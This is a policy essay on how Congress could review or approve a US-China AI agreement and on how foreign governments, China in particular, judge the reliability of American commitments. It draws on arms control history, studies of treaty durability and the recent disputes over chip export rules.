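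Congress had more success with Antarctica. In 1988 governments adopted a convention that would have allowed mining there under international rules. Congress passed a joint resolution urging the president not to send it to the Senate until he had negotiated stronger environmental protection. In 1991 governments banned mining there. France and Australia had also turned against the 1988 convention, so Congress was asking for something other governments already wanted.

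A resolution can also strengthen a president before a summit. In November 1985, Ronald Reagan's national security adviser wrote to congressional leaders to thank them for a resolution supporting Reagan's coming meeting with Mikhail Gorbachev. He called the resolution a "perfect send-off" (Reagan Library, 1985).

An early resolution on AI could call for equal duties and reliable verification, which members of both parties might support. Demanding a lasting American lead in computing power would do more harm to the negotiations.

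### Observers at the talks

By 1985 three arms control treaties from the 1970s were waiting for Senate approval. On January 3 that year, the Senate unanimously passed a resolution from its party leaders, Bob Dole and Robert Byrd, calling for a team of observers at arms talks with the Soviet Union. *Dole, Byrd Select Senate Observers for Arms Talks with Soviets* (1985), a release from Dole's office, names ten senators, five from each party, plus the two leaders as additional members. Byrd wanted the negotiators to hear senators' views "before final decisions on specific issues are made".

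The Senate Arms Control Observer Group went to Geneva that March for the opening of the talks. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group* explains that the group's members advised American negotiators and reported back to the Senate. They could also meet Soviet delegates informally, and they held closed briefings for other senators and their staff. The group later followed talks on conventional forces and chemical weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

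Few senators voted against either the 1987 missile treaty or the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, but conservatives held up the final vote on the first. They tried to amend its text in May 1988, when Reagan was about to meet Gorbachev again, and Byrd prepared to force an end to the debate (the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*).

The Senate widened the group's task in 1999 and renamed it the National Security Working Group. During the New START talks of 2009 and 2010, about half of the invited senators attended its meetings, but only two traveled to observe the negotiations. Jon Kyl, the leading Republican on the treaty, used the briefings to look for weaknesses in it. Senate staff responded by opening the meetings to everyone on the Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees and making sure a senior Democrat was there to answer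 him.

### A law requiring review

In 2015 Barack Obama planned to conclude the Iran nuclear deal without a vote in Congress. That March, 47 Republican senators signed an open letter by Tom Cotton warning Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke the deal. Senators Bob Corker, a Republican, and Ben Cardin, a Democrat, then worked out a bill requiring Obama to submit it to Congress for review. The Senate passed the bill by 98 to 1 and the House by 400 to 25. Obama had threatened to veto an earlier version, but he signed this one in May.

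The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act covered any agreement with Iran on its nuclear program, whether or not it was legally binding. Obama had to send Congress the full text for a review, which lasted 60 days because he submitted the deal in July. During the review, he could not lift the sanctions that Congress had imposed. As with a nuclear cooperation agreement, Congress could pass a joint resolution of disapproval, but opponents would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

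On September 10, 58 senators voted to end debate on the resolution, two short of the 60 needed. Four Democrats, including Chuck Schumer, voted with the Republicans. Two more attempts to end debate failed, so the resolution never reached a final Senate vote and the deal went ahead.

If Obama had submitted the Iran nuclear deal as a treaty, 34 senators could have defeated it, whereas under the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act the same number could have saved it by sustaining his veto of a resolution of disapproval. Senator Tom Cotton cast the only Senate vote against the act, arguing that the deal should be a treaty. The act gave members of Congress information and a chance to vote, but it didn't give the deal much protection, and Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 without asking Congress.

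A law like the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 could cover even a nonbinding AI deal with China. The Iran act had force because Obama needed to suspend sanctions to carry out the deal, and the act barred him from doing so while Congress reviewed it. An AI version could bar the president from loosening chip controls until the review ended. China hawks in both parties might vote for that. But clauses 3, 5 and 6, on testing, inspectors and a training cap, would still need separate legislation.

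### Funding conditions

Congress can use spending laws to stop an administration from carrying out an agreement early. Starting in 1998, it barred the Environmental Protection Agency from spending money on rules to implement the Kyoto Protocol before the Senate had approved the treaty. A similar condition could prevent an agency from hosting Chinese inspectors until Congress had voted on clause 5.

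Negotiators should welcome some funding conditions. Congress could pay for trial inspections of American data centers, for example, on condition that it received the results before the government offered China access. But spending laws usually last a year, so members could reopen the dispute every autumn.

### Whether consultation caused the later support

The observer group's influence is hard to measure despite its seemingly impressive record, as the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges, because senators of both parties already favored arms control when the group was most active. Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming, one of the group's first ten members, was among the five senators who voted against the 1987 treaty, although the Federation reports that every original member voted for it.

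Senators had a similar forum for New START but voted very differently. Only four of the 13 Republicans who supported that treaty belonged to the working group. This suggests that briefings rarely persuade members who don't want an agreement. The Senate had also set up a group to observe the climate talks in 1991, but the Kyoto Protocol still had no chance of approval.

The Panama treaties are better evidence that consultation can win votes, because it changed their text and they passed with one vote to spare. Presidents also need to judge which senators' warnings to believe. In October 1985, the Idaho Republican Steve Symms (1985) told Reagan that no new arms treaty with Moscow could win two-thirds of the Senate until the Soviets stopped violating earlier agreements. Less than three years later, the Senate approved such a treaty, with Symms among only five senators voting against it.

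### Proposals for AI in 2026

Several Democrats want a new committee on AI. In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan Senate select committee (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator Gallego's office published a letter asking for one that would hold hearings on national security and study how to set safeguards while keeping America's lead. Solender reported that Representative Ted Lieu privately suggested a House version to his party's leaders.

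The idea came up again when Schumer and Chris Van Hollen competed to lead the Senate's Democrats. In a letter to both, Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, proposed a select committee with enough "power and resources" to keep up with the technology. Van Hollen, who lost, had promised a joint committee of both houses (Giella, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also recommends a joint committee, in its case to deal with AI that automates AI research (*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*).

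These proposals mainly concern domestic regulation. Nobody appears to have proposed an observer group for the talks with China, or a bill requiring Trump to submit any AI deal with China to Congress. But Schumer has shown interest in being informed. In 2024 the Senate AI Working Group, which he led with another Democrat and two Republicans, asked the executive branch to share with Congress any memorandums of understanding on AI between the United States and other countries.

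An observer group would be quicker to set up than a committee with power over legislation, which existing committee chairs might resist. The group should include House members, because the stricter clauses need a law. Some could come from the House caucus on AI safety that began in November (Office of Representative George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI*, 2026). Two of its founders, Whitesides and Don Beyer, signed the September letter asking for AI talks with China. The third, Nathaniel Moran, is the Republican sponsor of the "kill switch" bill.

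The party leaders should choose some skeptics, such as Josh Hawley or Pete Ricketts, because their support would persuade other Republicans. They could avoid the trouble Kyl caused by giving the group two chairs who both want the talks to succeed. The negotiators should keep any written negotiating limits to themselves, but they could describe them to a few members in person.

### A calendar for the sample agreement

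This calendar assumes that Trump wants an agreement and that Congress passes two laws. The first would approve clauses 1 to 4 in advance, and a later one would deal with foreign inspectors and the training cap.

| Time | Negotiators | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2027 | Request permission under Circular 175; meet party leaders and committee chairs privately | Leaders name observers; committees receive their first briefings |
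| March–June 2027 | Discuss incident and training notices with China | Classified session on how well the United States could detect cheating; committees draft the first law |
| July–November 2027 | Negotiate testing and chip exports, with observers at one round or more | Hearings with AI companies; votes on the first law |
| December 2027 | Decide whether to keep clauses 5 and 6 | Observers privately estimate the votes for each clause |
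| January–March 2028 | Complete the text | Staff draft the implementing bill; classified session on inspections and secrets |
| April 2028 | Sign the agreement and send it to Congress | Sponsors introduce the second law |
| May–July 2028 | Answer questions from members | Hearings, then votes in both houses by the end of July |
| September 2028 | Prepare the notice of acceptance | Time in reserve to settle differences between the houses |

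The decision in December 2027 is the most important one. Clauses 5 and 6 have very poor prospects in this Congress, and the observers could confirm this before Trump and Xi publicly promised either clause. If negotiators dropped both, the first law would be enough, and the rest of the agreement could take effect in early 2028.

The end of July 2028 is the latest sensible date for a vote on the second law, because members will be campaigning after that and any delay could push the vote past the election. Congress can still approve an agreement in an election year. It approved the interim arms agreement in September 1972, and the Senate approved arms treaties in May 1988 and October 1992. An American who worked on the first of those treaties, signed in 1987, recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) that congressional interest grew partly because 1988 was an election year.

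A vote between the 2028 election and January would be a last resort. The Senate approved New START in the same period in 2010, but in 2012 many Republicans refused to consider any treaty during those weeks. An unfinished bill would expire on January 3, 2029. A treaty would remain with the Senate, but a new president taking office on January 20 could decide not to ratify it.

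## How foreign governments discount US promises

A president who takes office in January 2029 could abandon any AI agreement that Donald Trump had made, and a foreign government has to allow for that before it signs. It usually gives something up at the start and benefits over the following years, for as long as the United States keeps its commitments. The more it doubts that the United States will keep them, the more it discounts those later benefits, which can lead it to ask for more, offer less or refuse to sign.

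The United Arab Emirates has had this problem with AI chips. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, began removing Chinese equipment in 2023 to keep its access to American technology, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. Nine months later, the Biden administration issued a rule that capped chip exports to the UAE. G42 could not easily restore the Chinese equipment it had removed.

### Can the legal route make a promise more believable?

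In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a "two-level game", in which a leader bargains with a foreign government and, at the same time, with the legislators and groups at home whose approval the deal needs. Putnam distinguished leaders who break a promise by choice from those who want to keep it but can't get it approved, as happened to Woodrow Wilson with the League of Nations. Approval by Congress largely removes the risk of that second kind of failure, but a later president can still break the promise by choice.

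Martin (2003), in *The President and International Commitments*, argues that a treaty is a costly signal. Winning two-thirds of the Senate takes time and political effort, so a president who didn't intend to comply would probably choose an easier route. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, takes up a distinction between "sinking costs", which means spending effort or resources at the outset, and "tying hands", which means making it harder to back out later. A Senate campaign mainly sinks costs. It reveals the intentions of the president who undertakes it, but not those of a successor, who made no such effort. The vote does give a foreign government some evidence about the successor, because a treaty needs support from senators in both parties.

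Oona Hathaway thinks a congressional-executive agreement, which Congress approves by statute, binds the United States more firmly than a treaty, because the statute's domestic rules can outlast the agreement. In *Creating Strong International Commitments* (Opinio Juris, 2008), she suggests that Congress could, for example, bar tariffs from returning to their old level without a new statute. Two critics replied that the two kinds of agreement are about equally durable. A treaty's implementing legislation would also survive a withdrawal.

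Presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own. George W. Bush left the 1972 missile defense treaty over only a few objections in Congress, and a court dismissed the lawsuit that followed (Nevitt and Patel, 2026, *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*).

Statutes have weaknesses too. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for about a year. A president could treat a statutory cap on AI training the same way. In 2025 Trump also put emergency tariffs on Canada and Mexico, despite a trade agreement he had signed and Congress had approved. The agreement still gave them some protection, because he soon exempted goods that met its terms.

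### Do treaties last longer?

Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compares 7,966 treaties and executive agreements that appeared in the State Department's yearly list of agreements in force between 1982 and 2012. Only 5 percent were treaties. The paper treats an agreement as having ended when it drops off the list. After adjusting for the subject, the partner country, the president and the president's support in Congress, it estimates that a typical agreement had about a 14 percent chance of ending within the period if it was a treaty and 40 percent if it was an executive agreement.

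If Martin is right, the gap should be widest when a president has little support in the Senate, since a treaty then takes the most effort. Nyarko found a small difference in that direction. Treaties ended at a rate 73 percent lower than executive agreements under presidents with weak support, and 69 percent lower under those with strong support. He calls this evidence preliminary, because no president in the period could pass a treaty without votes from the other party.

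Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that many executive agreements end because their negotiators planned for them to end. The United States made four food agreements with Taiwan between the mid-1950s and 1967, changing the goods and quantities each time. Nyarko's method would count the end of each agreement as a failure, though the cooperation continued. Koremenos found in a random sample that executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have a fixed term and to deal with uncertain conditions. This is a serious problem for Nyarko's comparison, and it applies to AI agreements because a sensible training threshold may be out of date within two years.

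Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, adds that the State Department's list does not explain why an agreement ended, so a replacement looks the same as a withdrawal. An agreement that everyone ignores can also stay on the list for decades. He also doubts that foreign governments care much about Senate approval. Russia wanted the 2002 nuclear arms agreement to be binding, but US senators demanded that it be a treaty, though scholars often cite it as a case where the foreign partner insisted on Senate approval.

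Presidents may also choose treaties for promises that they already mean to keep and that both parties support. If so, the form would add nothing to the promise, and sending a disputed AI agreement to the Senate would not make it last as long as a tax treaty. Martin could accept much of this, because choosing a treaty signals sincerity only if sincere presidents do it more often than insincere ones. But a president then couldn't use Nyarko's figures to estimate how much durability he would gain by switching routes. The figures also provide little evidence about agreements that both houses approve after the signing, because there have been very few.

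### What withdrawals do to a country's reputation

States often leave agreements. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* counts over 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019, and the states most prone to leave include highly cooperative ones such as Canada and Sweden. A withdrawal that follows the agreed procedure therefore does not necessarily make a country look unreliable.

Leaving a treaty can make it harder for a country to reach later agreements. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) found, using data on all treaties registered with the United Nations, that after a country left a treaty, its fellow members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. Schmidt argues that the damage comes from direct experience of the withdrawal, which is why governments react so differently to the same public act. *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* (Schmidt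 2024) adds that an exit can hinder negotiations on other subjects. The modest average effect covers all kinds of treaties, and leaving a major security agreement could do more harm than leaving a minor one.

Surveys suggest that political division in the United States worries people abroad. Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin found in an experiment in several countries that polarization and divided government lowered confidence in American nuclear protection, while the party in power made little difference. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*, polarization undermined trust whichever party controlled the White House or Congress. The Democrats' gains in November would therefore not restore that trust by themselves, and from January the government will be divided. But the experiment tested ordinary people's views about nuclear weapons, and officials negotiating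 over AI might judge differently.

A foreign government can't rely on American voters to punish a broken promise either. Chaudoin (2012) told some participants in a survey experiment that their leader had broken a trade agreement. Only those without an existing view on trade reacted much. Trump left the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal even though, in polls cited by E-International Relations, 59 percent of Americans opposed leaving the first and 63 percent opposed leaving the second.

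### Three promises compared

Iran made most of its concessions under the 2015 nuclear deal before it got relief from the main sanctions. It removed about 13,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and filled a reactor core with concrete. The United States lifted sanctions in January 2016 and restored them in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. When Joe Biden tried to revive the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it, which he had no legal power to give.

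Iran has dealt with Washington since then. Nixon mentions a 2026 memorandum of understanding that followed that year's war and was arguably nonbinding as well. A government under enough pressure will accept a promise even when it strongly doubts that the promise will be kept.

The Paris Agreement required much less at the start, because each country sets its own nonbinding emissions target. The United States joined under Barack Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again on January 27, 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026). No other country has followed. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, concludes from experiments in the United States and Argentina that a withdrawal mainly sways the leader's own supporters. Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *After Exit*, links an institution's survival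 after an American exit to whether other countries take the lead. An AI agreement between two countries could not survive this way, because an American exit would leave only one member.

Senate approval helped keep the United States in the older UN climate convention through Trump's first term, but the country is now due to leave in 2027. It had already stopped taking part in 2025, when it missed the main meetings and failed to submit a required emissions report, according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal from the U.N. Framework*. The same article argues that the Senate's 1992 consent still stands, so a later president could rejoin without a new vote. If that is right, a treaty the Senate has approved is easier to rejoin than most people assume.

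The Missile Technology Control Regime is nonbinding and has lasted since 1987. Its members, now 35 countries, agree to restrict exports of missiles and their parts, each under its own laws. Presidents of both parties have kept the United States in it, though in 2020 Trump loosened how the United States interprets its rules on drones.

The missile regime and the Iran deal were both political commitments, so legal form can't explain why only one survived. Members of the missile regime restrain exports that they mostly don't want to make, and none had to give up much first. Congress backed the regime with a sanctions law in 1990, whereas most Republicans opposed the Iran deal from the start. Clause 4 of the sample agreement, on chip exports, could work like the missile regime among allies, but Clause 6, the cap on training, looks more like the Iran deal.

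### How allies have adapted

The Biden administration's January 2025 chip rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China and other rivals remained under tight restrictions. Most other countries, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel, faced caps. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule. Most buyers welcomed the change, but the terms of access had changed twice in four months, both times without a vote in Congress.

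The UAE and the United States have since traded in stages, which let each side see what the other was doing before it went further. Under a deal that Trump announced in May 2025, the UAE would get large numbers of advanced chips and finance American data centers at least as big as its own. American officials approved the first exports that autumn, after the UAE planned matching investments.

European lawmakers have been similarly careful with the 2025 tariff deal, in which the European Union said it planned to buy $40 billion of American AI chips. The lawmaker who led the European Parliament's work on the deal proposed that the EU's tariff cuts expire after 18 months. In January 2026 the Parliament stopped work on those cuts when Trump threatened new tariffs over Greenland, and resumed only after he dropped the threat. South Korea promised $200 billion in cash investments under its own deal,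 but limited payments to $20 billion a year.

Some governments are also trying to depend less on the United States. The EU plans to invest €20 billion in its own very large AI computing centers. This is weak evidence of distrust, because Europe would want an AI industry even if the United States were perfectly reliable, and the centers will probably run on American chips.

### A worked example

Suppose a partner would gain 10 points of benefit in each of ten years if the United States kept its promise, or 100 in total. If the chance of an American reversal is *q* each year, and a broken agreement is never restored, the expected benefit is 10 × [(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup> + … + (1 − *q*)<sup>10</sup>]. The yearly chances in the table are assumptions, chosen to follow Hathaway's ranking of the routes. They are much higher than the rates Nyarko's results imply (roughly 0.5 percent a year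 for treaties and 1.7 percent for executive agreements) because most agreements in his data were routine.

| Route | Assumed yearly chance of reversal | Chance of lasting ten years | Expected benefit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbinding commitment | 20% | 11% | 36 |
| Statute-anchored executive agreement | 15% | 20% | 46 |
| Treaty | 8% | 43% | 65 |
| Congressional-executive agreement with its own domestic law | 5% | 60% | 76 |

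If the partner had to give up something worth 50 at the start, it would refuse the first two routes and accept the others. If it had to give up only 5, it would accept any of them.

The president may have to wait for a statute. Suppose Congress took two years to pass one, leaving eight years of benefits. The expected benefit would fall from 76 to 64, well above the 36 from a nonbinding commitment that started at once. But Congress might reject the bill, so the wait is worthwhile for the partner only if the chance of passage is above 56 percent. That threshold rises to 71 percent with a four-year wait. With a six-year wait, the nonbinding commitment would be better even if passage were certain.

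Those thresholds apply only when the partner would accept either form. For clause 1, on incident notices, the president should not wait for a statute, since the partner gives up almost nothing and can have a statute later. If the partner would lose 50 under a training cap, it would reject a nonbinding version however soon it was offered, so a long delay does little harm.

The result depends heavily on how much a statute protects against reversal. If a president could stop enforcing it, so that the yearly chance of reversal were 15 percent instead of 5, the partner would refuse to give up 50 even in exchange for a law that passed immediately.

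Assuming the same chance of reversal every year is also unrealistic, because the Iran and Paris reversals followed changes of president. A promise Trump made in 2027 might be fairly safe until January 2029 and much riskier after that. A partner would therefore want most of its benefits in the first two years.

### Substitutes for a vote in Congress

**Reciprocal steps.** The partner can divide its concession into stages. If it gave up 5 points each year for an 80 percent chance of 10, instead of giving up 50 at the start, it would risk only 5 at a time, and even the nonbinding route would be worth accepting. For example, the two governments could lower a training cap gradually, with each cut depending on compliance with the last. But some concessions can't be divided, such as letting inspectors see a secret.

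Short terms can also make an agreement easier to accept. Koremenos gives the example of the 1962 coffee agreement, which set export quotas that Brazil wanted to keep and growing African producers wanted to change. Both sides could accept the quotas because the term was fixed, and governments later renegotiated them several times. If an AI agreement lasted two years and then needed renewal, the United States would be promising less, so a partner would have less to discount.

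Verification would let each government stop making concessions soon after the other cheated. But inspections cannot prevent a president from withdrawing openly, as Trump did from the Iran deal.

Washington can deliver some benefits early that a later president can't easily take back. Chips already installed in Abu Dhabi will keep running if the next administration stops exports, although they will need spare parts and software updates. But this also leaves Washington less protected, because it can't easily withdraw those benefits if the partner cheats.

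Company contracts could protect a partner against some changes of policy. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and said it would include this promise in its contracts with them. An American developer could similarly agree to give a foreign testing institute early access to its models for five years, and to pay damages if it stopped. The contract would remain in force under a new president but could not override an export ban, so it would protect the partner better against a change in the company's policy than against a change in the government's.

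## How Chinese officials and scholars judge US reliability

The leading American developers don't serve China, so contracts with them would do little for it, and Beijing would have to rely on the US government itself. Chinese officials often accuse the US government of breaking its word. They cite its actions, especially the treaties it has left and the chip rules it has tightened soon after talks, and seldom mention the Senate or the legal form of a promise.

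### Official complaints about US withdrawals

China's State Council Information Office set out many of the government's complaints in November 2025, in the country's first white paper on arms control in 20 years. The paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), accuses "a certain country" of undermining arms control by withdrawing from agreements. It cites the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, which George W. Bush left in 2002, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Donald Trump left in 2019.

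The Senate had approved both treaties almost unanimously, so China's main examples of American unreliability are agreements that the United States joined by the most demanding of the four legal routes.

Beijing's complaint is partly about losing advantages, since China benefited from both treaties without being a party to either. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses that might have stopped China's small nuclear force, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty kept the United States from building land-based missiles that China was free to build. The Trump administration cited China's missiles, along with Russian cheating, as a reason for leaving the INF Treaty.

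The white paper is milder on Iran. Its passage on the 2015 nuclear deal says China helped conclude the agreement and opposes "illegal sanctions", but does not mention the American withdrawal. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control* quotes an earlier Chinese paper, from Trump's first term, which said only that the Iran issue had taken "an unexpected turn". The earlier paper also criticized "pragmatism and double standards" in efforts to stop the spread of weapons, a phrase that reappears in the 2025 paper. Some of this is stock language, so it reveals little about how officials would judge a new US promise.

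In a June 2022 rebuttal of American criticism, the foreign ministry used a longer list that included the Iran deal, the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. The United States has changed course on Paris and the WHO at each change of president since 2021, so they show the risk that a new president will reverse US commitments better than the two missile treaties do.

China's oldest complaint of this kind is about arms sales to Taiwan. In a 1982 joint communiqué, the Reagan administration said it intended to reduce these sales gradually. Later presidents kept selling arms, citing a 1979 law in which Congress provided for Taiwan's defense. The US considers the communiqué a statement of policy, but China considers it a binding promise and argues that a domestic law cannot excuse breaking it. Chinese officials have therefore long seen an act of Congress take priority over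 what a president told them.

### State media

Chinese state media often avoid blaming Trump personally. *AI for good* (People's Daily Online, June 2026) complained that some American institutions, companies and politicians were smearing China's AI industry, even though Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in May to start an AI dialogue. It presented their agreement as sound and other Americans as the problem.

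The state broadcaster was also positive after the September summit. Its report, *中美AI “拐点”？* ("A 'turning point' for the US and China on AI?") (Lu, 2026), called the incident channel an important breakthrough. It traced the channel back through the Geneva talks and the nuclear promise Xi made with Biden, as though the change of president had hardly interrupted the work. It also quoted Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, as saying he understood that the channel was already running.

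Guancha, a nationalist news site, has been less polite about Trump. On September 26, just after the summit, Trump told reporters he "would rather not integrate" American and Chinese AI work because the United States was ahead, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he said joint action could leak secrets to China. Guancha's report accused him of slinging mud. It also quoted the foreign ministry's view that a few countries or companies cannot solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) lists disagreement about the UN's role among the obstacles to cooperation.

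### What Chinese scholars expect

Some Chinese scholars think American politics makes a lasting deal unlikely. In a 2024 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Wang Jisi and two colleagues at Peking University wrote that Chinese strategists saw little chance of US policy toward China changing course within a decade, whoever won that year's election. If they are right, a president who signs an agreement could not protect it from later politicians who want to look tough on China.

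In a September 2026 interview with Guancha, Wu Xinbo, who directs Fudan University's Center for American Studies, attributed Trump's interest in China to what he stood to gain. Trump wanted Chinese purchases to help Republicans in the midterm elections, Wu said, and China's support over Iran, Ukraine and North Korea. Wu was optimistic about the summit, but his explanation implies that Trump's commitment could fade when those interests change. The midterms are now over, but Trump may still want a farm deal because his party lost ground in agricultural states, according to a consultant cited in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

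Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist based in Shenzhen, has more confidence in a strong president. In an interview published on September 28, he argued that officials and think tanks used to design much of America's China policy, leaving the president as something of a "rubber stamp". Under Trump, he said, the two leaders agree first and their ministries then carry out the agreement, which is closer to how China works. Zheng also thought that both American parties accepted the need for stable relations.

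The chip rule that Washington issued seven weeks later complicates Zheng's argument. Either Trump was a strong president who approved a rule that disappointed Beijing, or he had less control over his government than Zheng supposed.

Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University also gives leaders more weight than institutions. In *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers* (2019), he argues that a leading country needs a reputation for keeping its promises, and that Trump had damaged America's. On this view, a different leader could restore that reputation or damage it further, and a Senate vote would not settle whether the United States would keep its promises.

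Others favor limited cooperation even without much trust. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, proposed in 2020 that the two countries discuss limits on military AI. In March 2024 Fu and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, joined Western scientists in signing a statement on "red lines" for AI, such as systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. Zheng also supports talks on AI risks and warns that arrangements will be hard to carry out unless AI companies agree with them.

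According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), American officials wanted a technical working group before the September summit, made up of experts with authority to negotiate. After many delays, they had to settle for a place in the trade talks.

In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment links China's nuclear build-up to its leaders' belief that the United States is fundamentally hostile. This is a reason to doubt that any legal form would reassure Beijing. A ratified treaty would not remove that belief, though years of compliance might weaken it.

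### The chip rules

American chip policy gives Beijing more recent evidence than the old treaties do, and it concerns AI directly.

| Date | American action | What happened around it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Required licenses for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market | The two countries were in a tariff war |
| May 2025 | Warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips | A tariff truce had been announced the day before; Beijing said the warning undermined it |
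| July–August 2025 | Let H20 sales resume, for a 15 percent share of the revenue | Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about security risks |
| September 2025 | Extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones | Trade talks had ended two weeks earlier; China tightened rare-earth exports, and both sides later suspended their measures |
| December 2025–May 2026 | Announced and then licensed sales of the more powerful H200 | Relations were improving before Trump's visit to Beijing |
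| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centers abroad | Trump and Xi were about to meet in Shenzhen |

US policy has been more erratic than hostile. Washington tightened its export rules soon after talks in May and September 2025, but it also let China buy a better chip than the one it had blocked. The administration made all these changes without a new vote in Congress.

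The November rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the US government fears that chips sent there will reach China. It took effect on November 19, the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

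China's commerce ministry said on November 17 that the rule departed from an "important consensus" between the two leaders, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion. Neither said which promise the United States had broken. In BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export office presented the rule as a way to stop companies from evading existing restrictions. There is no agreed text on future chip rules to consult, so an outsider cannot easily tell who is right.

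Beijing may have trouble working out whom to trust in Washington. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that Chinese officials blamed the rule on divisions inside the administration (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). But BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes an expert who had never seen another department write a BIS rule. The Treasury also leads the AI talks with China, so the officials negotiating with Beijing do not necessarily favor looser controls.

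### The dispute over copying models

American developers accuse Chinese developers of building models by "distillation", or training a model on another model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude.

Developers commonly distill their own models, and distillation is not in itself illegal. The American companies object because their terms forbid customers from using their models' answers to build a competitor. Chinese officials can see the companies' accusations as an excuse for new restrictions, and American officials can see the copying as a reason to doubt Chinese promises. Neither view shows that either government has broken an international commitment.

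The dispute would still complicate clause 6 of the sample agreement, which caps training. A developer that learns from a rival's model can reach a given ability with less computing power, so a Chinese company might stay below the cap and still catch up with an American model trained before the cap took effect.

### American doubts about China

American officials also accuse China of breaking promises. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama made a nonbinding commitment that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. In 2018 a senior National Security Agency official said that China was violating it. American officials can also cite China's failure to buy as much as it promised under the 2020 trade deal.

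China's record on crisis channels matters most for clause 1, which covers incident notices. China canceled several military talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the House visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defense minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. An AI incident channel would be little use if China closed it in the next dispute.

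The white paper will not reassure Americans who want more openness. In it, the Chinese government argues that countries should choose their own transparency measures, and that openness about "intentions and policies" is the most useful kind. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) found only a limited explanation of China's nuclear build-up. Rust argues in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (2025) that greater detail was never likely. A declaration of good intentions would not let the United States check whether China was complying with a training cap.

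China has, however, accepted foreign inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to China's State Council Information Office. This is a useful precedent for clause 5, although those inspectors worked for an international organization, not the United States.

### How much of the criticism is bargaining?

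China's public criticism is partly an attempt to get better terms. On November 13 a reporter asked whether proposed American limits on Chinese access to computing power would violate the trade truce. The foreign ministry did not answer directly but called on both sides to carry out the leaders' consensus, which put responsibility on Trump without accusing him of anything. Ng reports that two days after the commerce ministry's threat, Xi praised Trump's efforts to improve relations and said they would "go down in history".

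The timing also gave Beijing a reason to complain loudly. The trade truce runs until January 10, 2027, and the two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in December. According to China Money Network, China's suspension of its ban on exporting several critical minerals to the United States was due to end in late November. Officials who wanted the chip rule withdrawn would have called the rule a broken promise whether or not they believed it was one.

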